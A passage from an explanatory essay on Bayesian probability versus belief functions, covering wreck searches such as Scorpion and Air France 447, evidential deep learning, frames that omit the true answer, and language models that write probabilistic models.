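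John Lowrance built a tool for intelligence analysts called the Structured Evidential Argumentation System. Shafer writes that federal intelligence agencies eventually used it widely. Analysts answered questions on a graded scale, such as one from "very unlikely" to "very likely", rather than entering masses themselves. The program turned the answers into belief functions, discounted them and combined them by Dempster's rule.

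John Lemmer had complained that nobody had a technique for eliciting masses, and the scale at least gave analysts one they could use. It doesn't settle what the numbers mean, because whoever designs the scale decides how much support "likely" should give. Each intelligence question differs from the last, so the tool fits the forecast well. But wide use is only one of the two things Shafer could have meant by "more successful", and the number of agencies using a tool doesn't show how accurate their reports are.

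Sensor fusion, which means combining the readings of several instruments, is harder to assign to either method. A self-driving vehicle, for example, may divide the road ahead into small squares and estimate whether each is free or occupied. If no instrument has observed a square, a belief function leaves all belief uncommitted. If a laser scanner supports "free" to degree 0.8 and a radar supports "occupied" to degree 0.8, the conflict is 0.64, which may indicate that something is moving there. A Bayesian program that starts every square at 0.5 and trusts the instruments equally would give 0.5 in both cases, although its designer could add a separate record of which squares had been observed.

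This makes belief functions attractive for a task outside their niche. The same instruments produce readings many times a second, and engineers can test them against known objects for as long as they like. The forecast was that Bayesian methods would predominate where there is that much repetition.

### Looking for things lost once

Searches for lost ships and aircraft contradict the forecast in the other direction. The 1968 search for the submarine *Scorpion* used Bayesian methods even though no earlier loss closely resembled the *Scorpion*'s.

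John Craven, who led the analysis group, and Frank Andrews, a retired submarine captain, described ways the *Scorpion* might have been lost, according to INFORMS (2017), the American professional society for operations research. The mathematician Henry Richardson then had to turn their stories into a map that gave each cell of a search grid a probability.

After that, every empty search changed the map. If a cell has probability *p* and a search there would find the wreck with probability *d*, then after an empty search

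new probability of that cell = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

and the probability of every other cell is divided by 1 − pd. A cell with a probability of 10%, in a search that would succeed 80% of the time, drops to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. A cell with 5% elsewhere rises to 5.4%.

Richardson and Stone (1971) report in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion* that the wreck lay within 260 yards of the cell with the highest initial probability, although the numbers used to make the map were largely a matter of judgment.

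The search for Air France Flight 447 shows in more detail where such numbers come from. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Its last automatic messages implied that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of its last known position. After two years of failed searches, French investigators asked an American company, Metron, for a probability map. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the map was made.

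The analysts started with three distributions for the wreck's location. The first treated every point in the circle as equally likely. The second, based on nine earlier accidents in which pilots had lost control at cruising altitude, put the wreck close to the last known position. The third came from tracing floating bodies backwards through estimated winds and currents. After discussing these with the investigators, the analysts weighted the distributions 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. They then adjusted the combined map for the four failed searches.

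| Failed search | Chance of success if the wreck was there | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships looking for debris, June 2009 | at most 0.3 | Coast Guard tables for spotting a raft, then a judgment that the search had a 70% chance of being ineffective |
| Ships listening for the flight recorders' beacons, June–July 2009 | 0.77 | sound calculations, survival of beacons in past crashes, and a judgment about dependence |
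| Sonar, August 2009 | 0.9 | a cautious judgment |
| Sonar, April–May 2010 | 0.9 | a cautious judgment |

The first row uses the same arithmetic as discounting. The analysts thought it odd that aircraft had found nothing for almost six days, and allowed for a 70% chance that the search had been useless for reasons they didn't know. A user of belief functions who discounted the search by 70% would multiply each location's probability by the same factor.

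The 0.77 for the beacons involves the problem of sources that fail together. Each of the two beacons had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If they survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If they either both survived or both failed, the chance was 72%. The analysts didn't know which was right, so they gave independence a weight of 0.25 and complete dependence a weight of 0.75. So the Bayesian analysts also had to guess how two unreliable things were connected.

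The ships had listened over the area where the wreck lay and heard nothing, so this step cut the area's weight to less than a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Because they had doubts about the beacons, the analysts drew a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck's location had a high probability on that map. A beacon recovered from the wreck didn't work even with a charged battery. The investigators resumed the search near the centre of the circle and found the wreck after a week, on 3 April 2011.

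On the original numbers, if the wreck was in the area the ships covered, there was a 16% chance before they listened that both beacons had failed and a 23% chance that they would hear nothing. Hearing nothing therefore raised the probability that both had failed to 0.16/0.23, or about 70%. Stone and colleagues later thought they should have calculated the state of the beacons and the wreck's location together, which would have shown this.

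The distribution that treated the whole circle alike expressed something close to ignorance, so a user of belief functions would put its 0.35 weight on the circle as a single set. To decide where to look, they would have to divide that weight among the cells, and dividing it equally, as Smets recommended, gives the same map as the Bayesian method. The two methods differ when searches fail. If ships cover half the circle with a 90% chance of detection and find nothing, a Bayesian cuts the weight of that scenario by 45% before rescaling. Dempster's rule leaves the weight unchanged, because the wreck could still be in the other half.

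### From single searches to a routine procedure

The US Coast Guard came to use this kind of search routinely. *Early maritime applications of particle filtering* (Richardson, Stone and colleagues, 2003) dates the Coast Guard's first Bayesian planning program, CASP, to 1970 and its operational use to 1974. The program represented a lost boat by many imagined boats, called particles, each with a position and a weight. A planner could place them around a reported position, inside a known fishing ground or along a planned route. The program moved the particles with the winds and currents, and after an empty search it reduced the weights of those the searchers would probably have seen.

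Its successor, SAROPS, came into use in 2007. The user assigns a weight to each scenario and can choose up to 10,000 particles for each one (Kratzke, Stone and Frost, *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System*, 2010). Stone's *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* (2017) says that the Coast Guard uses the system routinely and that its planners need not be experts in Bayesian search. Metron's *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft, Ships, and People* credits it with helping to save scores of lives.

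In the 1970s the US Navy introduced a similar program for finding Soviet submarines in the Pacific, while some officers still planned searches by hand. Frost and Stone (2001) report in *Review of Search Theory* that 73% of the 48 searches planned with the program succeeded, against 32% of the 157 planned by hand. Under five other definitions of success, the program's success rate was 1.9 to 3.1 times the manual rate. Officers chose which method to use, which could have biased the result, but the Navy's analysts found that officers tended to save the unfamiliar program for the harder searches.

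This is better evidence than most expert systems have, but it compares Bayesian planning with manual planning, and nobody tried belief functions. Lawrence Stone or his colleagues planned many of the famous searches and wrote most of the accounts, which focus on successes. The same methods did not find Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014. The plane crashed six hours after its last known position, and the priority search area was 60,000 square kilometres, more than three times the whole circle for the Air France wreck. The authorities called off that search in January 2017. By then, Bayesian analysts had recommended searching another 25,000 square kilometres, but nobody searched that area at the time.

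Shafer's forecast treats a system's use as either repeated or unusual, and a search is both. Stone and colleagues explain that they use subjective probabilities because nobody can crash an aircraft a thousand times to see where it lands. But winds, currents, sonar and the drift of a body in water have been studied many times, so a search that combines them in a new way can draw on existing records. The same program also combines them each time, so its builders can improve it.

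Another advantage of searches is that they correct mistaken starting probabilities. Suppose an object is in one of two places, the searchers give the wrong place a probability of 99%, and a search of the right place has a 50% chance of finding the object. Each empty search of the wrong place halves the odds that the object is there, so after seven the other place is the better bet. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) proves more generally that, for an object that doesn't move, the true chance of finding it under the best search plan approaches 1 as the search time grows, even though the plan uses the searchers' own probabilities.

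That protection depends on having time to search again and on giving the right place some probability. It doesn't help a person in cold water, and it wouldn't have helped Shafer with the question of his house, where he had no further evidence to collect. A bad prior does less harm in a search at sea than in an audit because each search attempt produces new evidence.

### Belief functions inside neural networks

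On the other side, the largest departure from the forecast came from machine learning. A neural network is a program that adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit its training examples. An ordinary network that classifies images or patients gives each possible answer a probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so the network has to divide all its belief among those answers, even for a case unlike anything in its training data.

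Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, had the network produce an amount of evidence for each answer instead. With *K* possible answers and evidence *e* for each, the rule is

S = the total of all the evidence + K

belief in an answer = e / S, and uncommitted belief = K / S

Suppose the jaundice patient has four possible causes to consider, and the network gives 12 units of evidence to gallstones, 4 to hepatitis and none to the others. Then S, the total evidence plus the number of causes, is 16 + 4 = 20. The belief in gallstones is 12/20 = 0.6, the belief in hepatitis is 4/20 = 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 is uncommitted. To get ordinary probabilities, the method divides the uncommitted part equally among the four causes, which gives gallstones 0.65, hepatitis 0.25 and each of the others 0.05. A patient unlike any in the training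 data should get no evidence for any cause, which leaves all the belief uncommitted.

These are a simple kind of belief function, with masses only on single answers and on the whole frame. But the network learns them from thousands of cases with known answers, so this is repeated use with plentiful records. Other networks, such as those in the 2026 work on differentiable belief-function layers, have Dempster's rule built into one of their layers and learn the masses in the same way.

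Critics showed that the units of evidence can't be read as a count of similar patients. Shen, Ryu and colleagues analysed a wide class of these methods in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), building on earlier work by Viktor Bengs and colleagues. They found that the uncommitted belief doesn't shrink to zero even with unlimited data.

The reason is that training improves the network's average score across patients. If 80% of a certain kind of patient have gallstones and 20% have hepatitis, the same evidence gives the best average whether there were ten such patients or ten thousand. In one common version, a number the designer chooses before training fixes the total evidence. If the designer chooses 100, a sufficiently flexible network ends up with 80 units for gallstones and 20 for hepatitis in both cases, and leaves 4/104, or about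 4%, uncommitted. If the evidence were a count of patients, ten patients would leave 4/14, or 29%, uncommitted, and ten thousand would leave 0.04%.

Shen and colleagues accepted that the method can do well at practical tasks such as spotting unfamiliar inputs, but argued that it does so despite measuring uncertainty poorly and works more like a detector of unusual cases. They proposed accounting for how differently the trained network might have turned out, for example by training several networks on different samples of the data and seeing how much they disagree. This takes more computing, and avoiding that was a large part of the method's original appeal.

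After the critique, Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, let the network describe its uncertainty with a wider family of distributions and reported better results on difficult data. A wider family can make the warnings more useful, but it doesn't make the evidence a count as long as training still averages a score over one patient at a time. So in 2026 the 2024 objection still applies to networks trained this way, and the practical case for them depends on tests of how well they flag the cases they get wrong.

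Research on belief functions has moved toward learning from data. The call for papers for *BELIEF 2026*, the Belief Functions and Applications Society's conference in Nanjing in October 2026, emphasized links between machine learning, statistical inference and uncertain reasoning. It invited papers on applications including medical diagnosis, image processing, transport, energy, reliability, and business and economics. It did not list auditing or intelligence analysis, though business and economics could cover auditing.

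### Other reasons for the outcome

Which method people use depends on the available software as well as the kind of problem. Schocken attributed the popularity of certainty factors in the 1980s largely to the software kits that included them. HUGIN similarly helped make Bayesian networks popular, since a builder could buy it without working out how to update a network.

Computing limits mattered too, particularly early on. The Coast Guard's mainframe in the 1970s had so little memory that CASP kept its particles on disk and read them in one at a time. A probability map of 400 cells needs 400 numbers, while a belief function could in principle need more than 10¹²⁰, one for each set of cells. Evidence about a search would use only a handful of those sets, so storage can't be the whole explanation, but the possible size would have put off anyone choosing a method for such a machine.

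Habit slowed the adoption of even the methods that worked. Frost and Stone describe how, some time after 1963, Coast Guard planners modified their manual method in ways that contradicted the theory behind it. In 2001 four computer tools for planning rescues, including the Coast Guard's own, still had the manual method's limits, and CASP's basic design was more than 25 years old. As for belief functions, Shafer himself stopped working mainly on them around 1990, and the collaboration on auditing wound down after he left Kansas in 1992. By then most of the research was in Europe. An accounting firm looking for someone to build or maintain a belief-function system would have had few people to ask, whereas any introductory probability course covers Bayes's theorem.

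The biggest change was that many repeated prediction tasks went to machine learning, which needs neither a network of causes nor an expert's masses. In electromyography, for example, Yoo, Yoo and colleagues trained a neural network on 376 needle recordings from 57 patients who had a muscle disease, a nerve disease or neither (*Deep Learning outperforms physicians in myopathy and neuropathy classification*, 2026). Its median accuracy was 70%, against 55% for six experienced physicians who saw the same recordings and no other information about the patients.

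This is a much narrower task than MUNIN's, which covered many diseases and several at a time, and 57 patients from one hospital is a small sample. The network's errors were also more uniform than the physicians'. Nearly all its trained versions gave the same wrong answer for ten recordings that most of the physicians got right, while the reverse happened for only three. But nobody had to describe how a damaged nerve changes a signal, or estimate how often it does.

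A network of this kind estimates the probability of a disease directly from records, without separating priors from likelihoods. Most of the hospital models whose calibration drifted work in the same way. They are used where Shafer expected Bayesian designs to predominate, and they depend on the stable chances he described. But few of them are Bayesian designs in his sense, in which a person decides which questions to ask and which judgments to combine. Some newer systems also do part of that person's work by writing a probability model for each new question.

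## What if the possible answers are not known in advance?

A program that writes a model for each new question still has to start from a frame, as MYCIN did. Bayes's theorem and Dempster's rule both need a frame that contains the true answer and has enough detail to express the evidence. If either condition fails, the arithmetic still produces a result, because both rules only redistribute probability or belief among the answers already in the frame.

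### A clue that the frame can't express

In Shafer's burglary example, a clue that suggests an inside job is useless unless Holmes's frame distinguishes insiders from outsiders, whichever method he uses.

Suppose Holmes wants to know whether the burglar was tall, and his frame contains only "tall" and "short". He finds that somebody opened the window from the inside, which supports an inside job to degree 0.75. As far as he knows, an insider could be tall or short, so the clue puts all its mass on "tall or short" and does not help him. If he then divides each answer according to whether the burglar was an insider or an outsider, and learns that nobody in the household is tall, the same clue gives a belief of 0.75 that the burglar was short.

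A Bayesian Holmes has to judge how likely the clue is if the burglar was tall and how likely it is if he was short. Unless he thinks of insiders, he has no reason to give different numbers. Suppose he does think of them, and at first considers an insider and an outsider equally likely. Half of the outsiders and none of the insiders are tall, and an insider is four times as likely as an outsider to leave this clue. The clue then raises the probability of an inside job from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the probability that the burglar was tall from 0.25 to 0.10.

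Shafer recalls that he wrote his 1976 book to explain a conjecture about splitting answers in this way. He measured the weight of an item of evidence as −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the degree of support it gives, so that the weights of independent items supporting the same answer add up. He conjectured that, for belief functions made up of simple items like Fred's remark, moving to a finer frame never reduces the total weight of evidence against an answer. Nevin Zhang later proved the main point, so a coarse frame can understate the evidence against an answer.

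Holmes can't split answers forever because each split requires more judgments, and Shafer accepts that an analyst has to settle on some level of detail. Leaving the true answer out of the frame can do more damage than using too little detail, which loses Holmes a clue but still includes the truth.

### A disease that is not on the list

The jaundice patient's frame had four causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. Suppose the patient instead has haemolysis, in which red blood cells break down too fast and release more yellow pigment than the liver can clear. A doctor records three findings: normal liver enzymes, anaemia and an enlarged spleen. The table gives made-up rates for each finding, and the findings are independent given the disease.

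| Cause | Prior | Normal enzymes | Anaemia | Enlarged spleen | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0.4 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.006 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.2 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 0.967 |
| Gallstones | 0.3 | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.005 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.1 | 5% | 30% | 5% | 0.023 |

The probability of cirrhosis rises from 0.20 to 0.45 after the first finding, 0.77 after the second and 0.97 after the third, because all three findings, though uncommon in cirrhosis, are rarer still in the other listed diseases. If the list had included haemolysis, with a prior of 0.02 and the three findings present in 90%, 90% and 80% of cases, the final probabilities would have been 0.80 for haemolysis and 0.19 for cirrhosis.

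Multiplying along each row and adding the products gives 0.0033, so if the list is complete, only about one jaundice patient in 300 should have all three findings. Such a small total is a warning that the list may be incomplete, but Bayes's theorem divides by the total, so the answer doesn't show it. A program could report the total, though a small total proves little by itself, because any particular sequence of ten tosses of a fair coin has a chance of less than one in a thousand. The builders would need to know which totals are normal for patients whose disease is on the list, and they can learn that only after the program has been used for many patients.

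With belief functions, the doctor might assign a mass of 0.9 to the three causes other than hepatitis, because normal enzymes count against it. For the anaemia, the doctor might assign 0.6 to "cirrhosis or pancreatic cancer", and for the enlarged spleen, 0.8 to cirrhosis, the only listed cause that often produces one. The rest of each item's mass stays on the whole frame. Dempster's rule then gives a belief of 0.80 in cirrhosis and 0.92 in "cirrhosis or pancreatic cancer". The three items of evidence do not conflict, so nothing suggests that the list is wrong.

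Next, an ultrasound scan shows a normal liver, which the doctor treats as support of 0.9 for "not cirrhosis". This contradicts the evidence from the spleen, and the conflict is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.28. Pancreatic cancer now leads with a belief of 0.39, against 0.29 for cirrhosis, although no finding pointed to pancreatic cancer in particular. If a normal scan occurs in 5% of patients with cirrhosis and 95% of the others, the Bayesian analysis still gives cirrhosis a probability of 0.60, and the analysis's total drops to about one patient in 3,800.

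### Adding "something else"

The obvious fix is to add a catch-all answer, "something else", to the list, with a prior of perhaps 0.02. Its likelihood is the chance that a patient with an unlisted disease would have these three findings. The table shows how much depends on this likelihood.

| Chance of the findings under "something else" | Probability of "something else" | Probability of cirrhosis |
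|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

The right value is an average over every disease the doctor left out, weighted by how common each one is. To calculate it, the doctor would have to name those diseases, and could then add them to the list.

Past records can get around this problem. In the 1971 trial at Leeds, 8 of the 304 patients (2.6%) had an illness that was not on the program's list. At that rate, 6,000 patients would include about 160 with unlisted illnesses, enough to estimate roughly how often each finding occurs among them. The estimate would cover only unlisted illnesses the hospital had already seen, and a new one could look quite different. Someone facing a question for the first time has no such records. Shafer, for example, could not say how likely the stubs of lumber in his attic were under an explanation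 he hadn't thought of.

Belief functions don't require a likelihood for the catch-all, but they have a similar problem. An enlarged spleen may point to cirrhosis among the listed diseases, but it could also come from an unlisted one. The doctor should therefore put the 0.8 on "cirrhosis or something else", and do the same for the other findings. The plausibility of "something else" then stays at 1, and the belief in cirrhosis stays at 0, no matter how many such findings there are. Only evidence that rules out unlisted diseases, such as a biopsy that shows the scarring itself, can support cirrhosis alone. For any other finding to do so, the doctor has to judge how strongly it counts against diseases nobody has named, which is the judgment the Bayesian could not make.

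### Keeping the conflict

*Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000) describes a different solution, which is to stop rescaling. In its example, a witness you consider 70% reliable says the killer was male, and the only male suspects are Phil and Tom. This puts a mass of 0.7 on "Phil or Tom". When you learn that Phil is innocent, the 0.7 moves to Tom, and the model is named after such transfers.

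Suppose the only other suspect is a woman, and Tom turns out to have an alibi as well. No suspect is left to receive the 0.7. Dempster's rule deletes it and rescales the remaining 0.3, so the belief that the woman is guilty becomes 1. Smets instead moves the 0.7 to the empty set, which contains no answers, and leaves the woman with 0.3.

Smets gives two ways to read a mass on the empty set. In the open-world reading, the frame may not contain the truth, so the killer may be a man who isn't listed. In the other, the sources conflict, so the witness may be wrong. The mass is the same in both cases. Smets left the open-world reading aside in this article, having discussed it elsewhere.

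After the jaundice patient's scan, Smets's rule leaves 0.72 on the empty set, 0.11 on pancreatic cancer and 0.08 on cirrhosis. If the frame had included haemolysis, and the doctor had put it in every set of causes compatible with a finding, the 0.72 would have gone to haemolysis, the only cause that fits both the enlarged spleen and the normal liver. This example is the strongest case for the open-world reading.

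The right disease was also missing from the list before the scan, yet the mass on the empty set was zero then. A missing answer produces conflict only when the evidence excludes every listed answer, and three findings that happen to resemble cirrhosis don't exclude cirrhosis. A large mass can also build up on the empty set when no answer is missing, because mass never leaves the empty set. If each new report contradicts a tenth of the remaining mass, ten reports put 65% of the total mass there. When someone has to act, Smets's method turns masses into probabilities by rescaling them and dividing them among the listed answers. The user then loses the warning that the mass on the empty set gave, unless the program displays it separately.

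### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, who set out an influential Bayesian theory of decisions in 1954, saw a related problem in his own theory. He called the simplified set of possibilities a person considers when making one decision a "small world". (Shafer's "small worlds of experience" are instead bodies of evidence.) A "grand world" would distinguish everything that could ever matter to that person. Savage thought nobody could plan on that scale, but he had no satisfactory test of when a small world was good enough.

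An outcome in a small world is a gamble in a larger one. In one of Savage's examples, a man chooses between a sedan and a convertible as if each car were a definite benefit. But the convertible may be worth having only if he manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm, and the small world doesn't include holidays.

The 10% rule for appendicitis assumed that a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, but that ratio also depends on conditions that are not on the list. Suppose that 2% of the patients without appendicitis have an unlisted condition that makes surgery 50 times as harmful as usual. The average harm of an unnecessary operation is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98, and the threshold rises to 18%. If a new finding raises the 2% to 10%, the average harm becomes 5.9 and the threshold 40%, so the finding can change the right decision even if the probability of appendicitis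 stays the same.

Shafer proposed an answer in a paper that he finished in 1982 but did not publish until 2016. He argued that people's goals, like their beliefs, have limited detail. A person can judge an action by the goals it is likely to achieve, without valuing every detail of its consequences. This suits belief functions, which also let a person assign belief to a group of answers without dividing that belief among them. It is a reasonable account of how people decide, and it avoids an endless description of consequences. But a surgeon whose main goal is the patient's survival can still miss a danger that nobody has listed.

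### Designing the argument

A good doctor who saw a normal liver and an enlarged spleen would ask what else enlarges a spleen. None of these repairs makes a system do that. Asking it changes the question, which is part of what Shafer called design, and the expert systems of 1985 left that to people.

In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Shafer (1987) again challenged artificial intelligence researchers to build systems that can design probability arguments, and he challenged statisticians to explain how they design them. Meeting the second challenge would help with the first, because it is hard to program a procedure that the people who use it have never described.

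In the 1990s researchers automated part of the work. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman wrote a program that inferred what characters in short stories were planning by building a separate Bayesian network for each story. Kathryn Laskey and Suzanne Mahoney proposed storing knowledge as fragments of networks, which a program could copy and join to suit each case. One fragment might describe how a witness's honesty affects their report, and the program would copy it for each witness in the case. Laskey later developed the idea into a formal language, multi-entity Bayesian networks, which *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) still cites.

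These programs removed the need to draw one fixed network for every case, but they could only recombine fragments that people had already written. A program with fragments for burglars, windows and witnesses could not include the possibility that the burglar had stood on a stool until someone wrote a fragment about stools.

### Models written on demand

Language models removed much of that restriction. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can write computer code as well as prose, so it can draft a model of a situation for which nobody has prepared any pieces.

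Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, used this ability to study how people reason about new situations. Their system received short descriptions of sports contests. In one of them, Kay beat Avery at tug-of-war but pulled a shoulder muscle, and the question was what would happen in later matches. The system worked in stages:

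1. The language model translated each statement and question into a line of code.
2. It wrote out relevant background knowledge in ordinary English, such as that an injury weakens an athlete in later matches, and listed which quantities depend on which. It produced eight versions and scored them, and the system kept the best.
3. It wrote a probabilistic program, which is a program that makes random draws, for instance of each athlete's strength and effort.
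4. The computer ran the program many times, discarded every run that contradicted the known results, and read the answers off the remaining runs.

The last stage does Bayesian conditioning by brute force. With the jaundice patient's four-cause list, such a program would discard about 300 runs for each one it kept. A high discard rate is the same warning as the small total in Bayes's theorem. A system could respond by asking the language model for a different program, but Wong and colleagues' system accepted the first program that ran and returned answers.

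The researchers tested the system in three experiments on tug-of-war, canoe racing and a biathlon. The first gave participants a full account of how strength and effort affect results, and the second left most of that out. For the third, other volunteers made up new details, such as an energy drink or a sleepless night, that would change their own predictions. Each experiment had between 20 and 80 participants, who answered eight questions about every contest. The researchers compared these answers with those of the system and of the same language model without the program-writing stages. They also compared them with the answers of programs they had written by hand, except in the third experiment, because those programs could not account for the volunteers' details.

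The system's answers agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. They were generally closer to people's answers than the language model's own answers were, with the largest gap in the third experiment. In the biathlon, the system and the language model did about equally well. The language model on its own tended to change its answers too much after a surprising result, so one loss by a strong athlete could reverse its estimate of who was stronger.

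The third experiment comes closest of the three to an open-ended problem, but it was small, with nine contests and 20 human judges. The researchers kept only details about a single athlete and left out general ones such as rain. The system could handle statements about the order of events, such as a runner being fast until he rolled his ankle, only after the researchers added an example of how to represent that order. The language model was Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, and Wong and colleagues expected stronger models both to write better programs and to answer better without programs.

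A language model with this much general knowledge would probably have put haemolysis on the jaundice patient's list, which is a large practical gain. But once it has written a program, the frame is closed again, and the program cannot consider anything that was not included in the description or added by the language model.

### When no factor fits

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, came across the limits of a frame in a different form. Their system chooses between two outcomes, such as whether or not to build a charging station at a certain location. A language model first lists factors that could matter, each with its possible values. It then rates random combinations of these values in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The system turns the words into preset percentages, with "likely" as 80%, and fits a probability for each factor value so that the combined results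 come as close as possible to the ratings. For factor values that give the outcome probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the combined probability is

p₁ × p₂ × … / [p₁ × p₂ × … + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …]

Two factor values with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.6 give a combined probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. The formula assumes that the two outcomes have equal priors and that the factors are independent. Feng and colleagues also assume that the list of factors is complete.

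In the main test, people judged which of two conditions, such as two facts about a site, supported an outcome more strongly, or whether they supported it equally. The system had to reproduce 350 such judgments. The table shows its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. BIRD's scores are for the version that used Llama 3.1.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
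| GPT-4, giving a probability for each condition separately | 0.29 |
| Random guessing | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, shown both conditions together | 0.54 |
| BIRD with a preset probability for each factor value | 0.57 |
| BIRD with fitted probabilities | 0.59 |

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did worse than guessing when it assigned numbers to conditions one at a time, but much better when it could compare them. In the version with preset numbers, a factor value counted as 75% if the language model classified it as supporting the outcome, 50% if neutral and 25% if opposing. Fitting the numbers instead raised the score by only 0.02, so most of the gain seems to have come from sorting the factors.

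The differences were smaller when the task was to pick the right outcome. On three sets of questions, BIRD with Llama 3.1 was right 92.3%, 74.3% and 73.0% of the time, compared with 90.8%, 72.6% and 71.5% for the same language model reasoning step by step. With the older Llama 2, BIRD did worse than step-by-step reasoning on two of the three sets.

When a condition matched none of the listed factors, BIRD answered "unknown", and Feng and colleagues left those cases out of both tests. They argued that this was fair because the choice of cases didn't depend on the right answers and because another method could deal with the unknowns. This is a reasonable way to compare methods on the cases BIRD can handle, but the frame was inadequate in the excluded cases, so the scores don't show what happens when the list of factors is too short.

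Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) address those cases in *ANCHOR*. A longer list of factors leaves fewer unknowns, but more of the factors overlap, and a formula that assumes independence then counts the same evidence more than once. Their system generates a long list, sorts it into themes, and builds two models. One treats the factors as independent and the other adds hidden common causes, and the system takes a weighted average of their answers. They report far fewer unknowns and more reliable probabilities than the language model gave by itself. The trade-off, as in earlier expert systems, is that every addition to the frame requires a judgment about how it depends on what is already there. In this system the language model makes that judgment too.

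### What supports a language model's numbers?

The language model wrote two numbers into the program for Kay's injury. It gave an athlete a 5% chance of pulling a shoulder muscle in any match, and it set pulling strength after that injury to 70% of normal. Suppose Kay's strength is 60 and Avery's is 50, and both try equally hard. After the injury Kay pulls with 42 and loses. If the figure were 90%, Kay would pull with 54 and win. The predicted winner changes at about 83%, and no record of injured athletes determined whether the language model's figure fell above or below that.

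Such a number has some basis, since the training text includes plenty about sports injuries, but nobody can trace it to a particular body of experience, as one can trace Fred's 80% to years of acquaintance. A close match with human judgments doesn't make up for this. Wong and colleagues rightly used people's answers as their standard because they were studying how people think, but the contests were invented and had no true results to predict.

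Builders still have a strong incentive to use probabilities from language models. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) traces the slow adoption of Bayesian networks in management to the work of getting conditional probabilities from experts, and proposes that language models help to supply them. PROSPECTOR's builders had the same difficulty and asked geologists. A language model will produce a figure for any entry in the table, so a builder no longer has to leave one blank. All four systems described here write Bayesian models, and none leaves belief uncommitted where evidence is lacking.

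*ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in this way for medical interviews. The system builds a Bayesian network from a small set of patient notes and medical reference pages. There were too few notes to estimate probabilities from, so a language model estimated how common each disease is and how strongly it produces each symptom. After each answer in an interview, the network updates the disease probabilities, and a language model uses them to choose the next question.

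The network also has a catch-all for symptoms, called a leak, which is the chance that a symptom appears without any listed cause. Saley and colleagues set it to 0.001 for every symptom. Suppose two diseases are equally likely and only one causes headaches, with a strength of 0.3. The patient has a headache unrelated to either disease. With a leak of 0.001, the headache is 300 times as likely under the disease that causes it, and that disease's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.997. With a leak of 0.05, it would rise to 0.87. Headaches are far more common than one in a thousand, so with such a small fixed leak the network tends to attribute every stray symptom to a disease.

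The leak also doesn't allow for an unlisted disease. The network assumes that exactly one disease on its list is present and rescales the probabilities over that list, as in the jaundice example. One test used made-up patients, each with one of 49 conditions. Of these, 144 patients were for building the network and 882 for testing it, while another language model played the patient. The system ranked the true diagnosis higher than language models did alone or with retrieved documents, and smaller language models gained the most. That is good evidence that an explicit calculation helps a weak model keep track of an interview. But no patient had a condition outside those 49, so the test could not show how well the system works when the true disease is missing from its list.

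*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues against treating a language model's output as a probability at all, because the scores behind its choice of words come from training on text and have no formal connection to the tables in a Bayesian network. The paper recommends treating the output as a report from a fallible source, which shifts the network's probabilities by a likelihood ratio but is not taken as certain. If a language model reads a patient's message as describing breathlessness, and it does so nine times as often for patients who are breathless as for those who are not, the odds of breathlessness go up ninefold. A Bayesian would treat Fred the same way. This method requires a record of how often the language model is right, and the paper leaves open when such ratios can be derived from the model's own scores.

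Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, relied more heavily on generated programs. A language model made up 14,912 situations in sport, health care and other fields and wrote a probabilistic program for each. The researchers ran the programs and trained two small language models to reproduce the resulting probabilities. On new situations, the trained models came much closer to the programs' answers than they had before training. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, was further from those answers than a Llama with 8 billion parameters and without this training. Because a language model wrote the programs used to judge the answers, a disagreement could mean that Gemini reasoned badly or that the program was a poor model of the situation.

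Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained models on seven outside benchmarks with their own answers, and found improvements in estimation and calibration. These results are stronger evidence, and they suggest a way to check models written on demand. Each question may be new, but the same language model writes every program, so its builders can collect its forecasts on thousands of different questions and check their calibration. A good record would be evidence that the language model designs arguments well, but not that the 70% in Kay's case is right. It would apply only to questions like those in the collection, and someone would have to decide which questions are alike.
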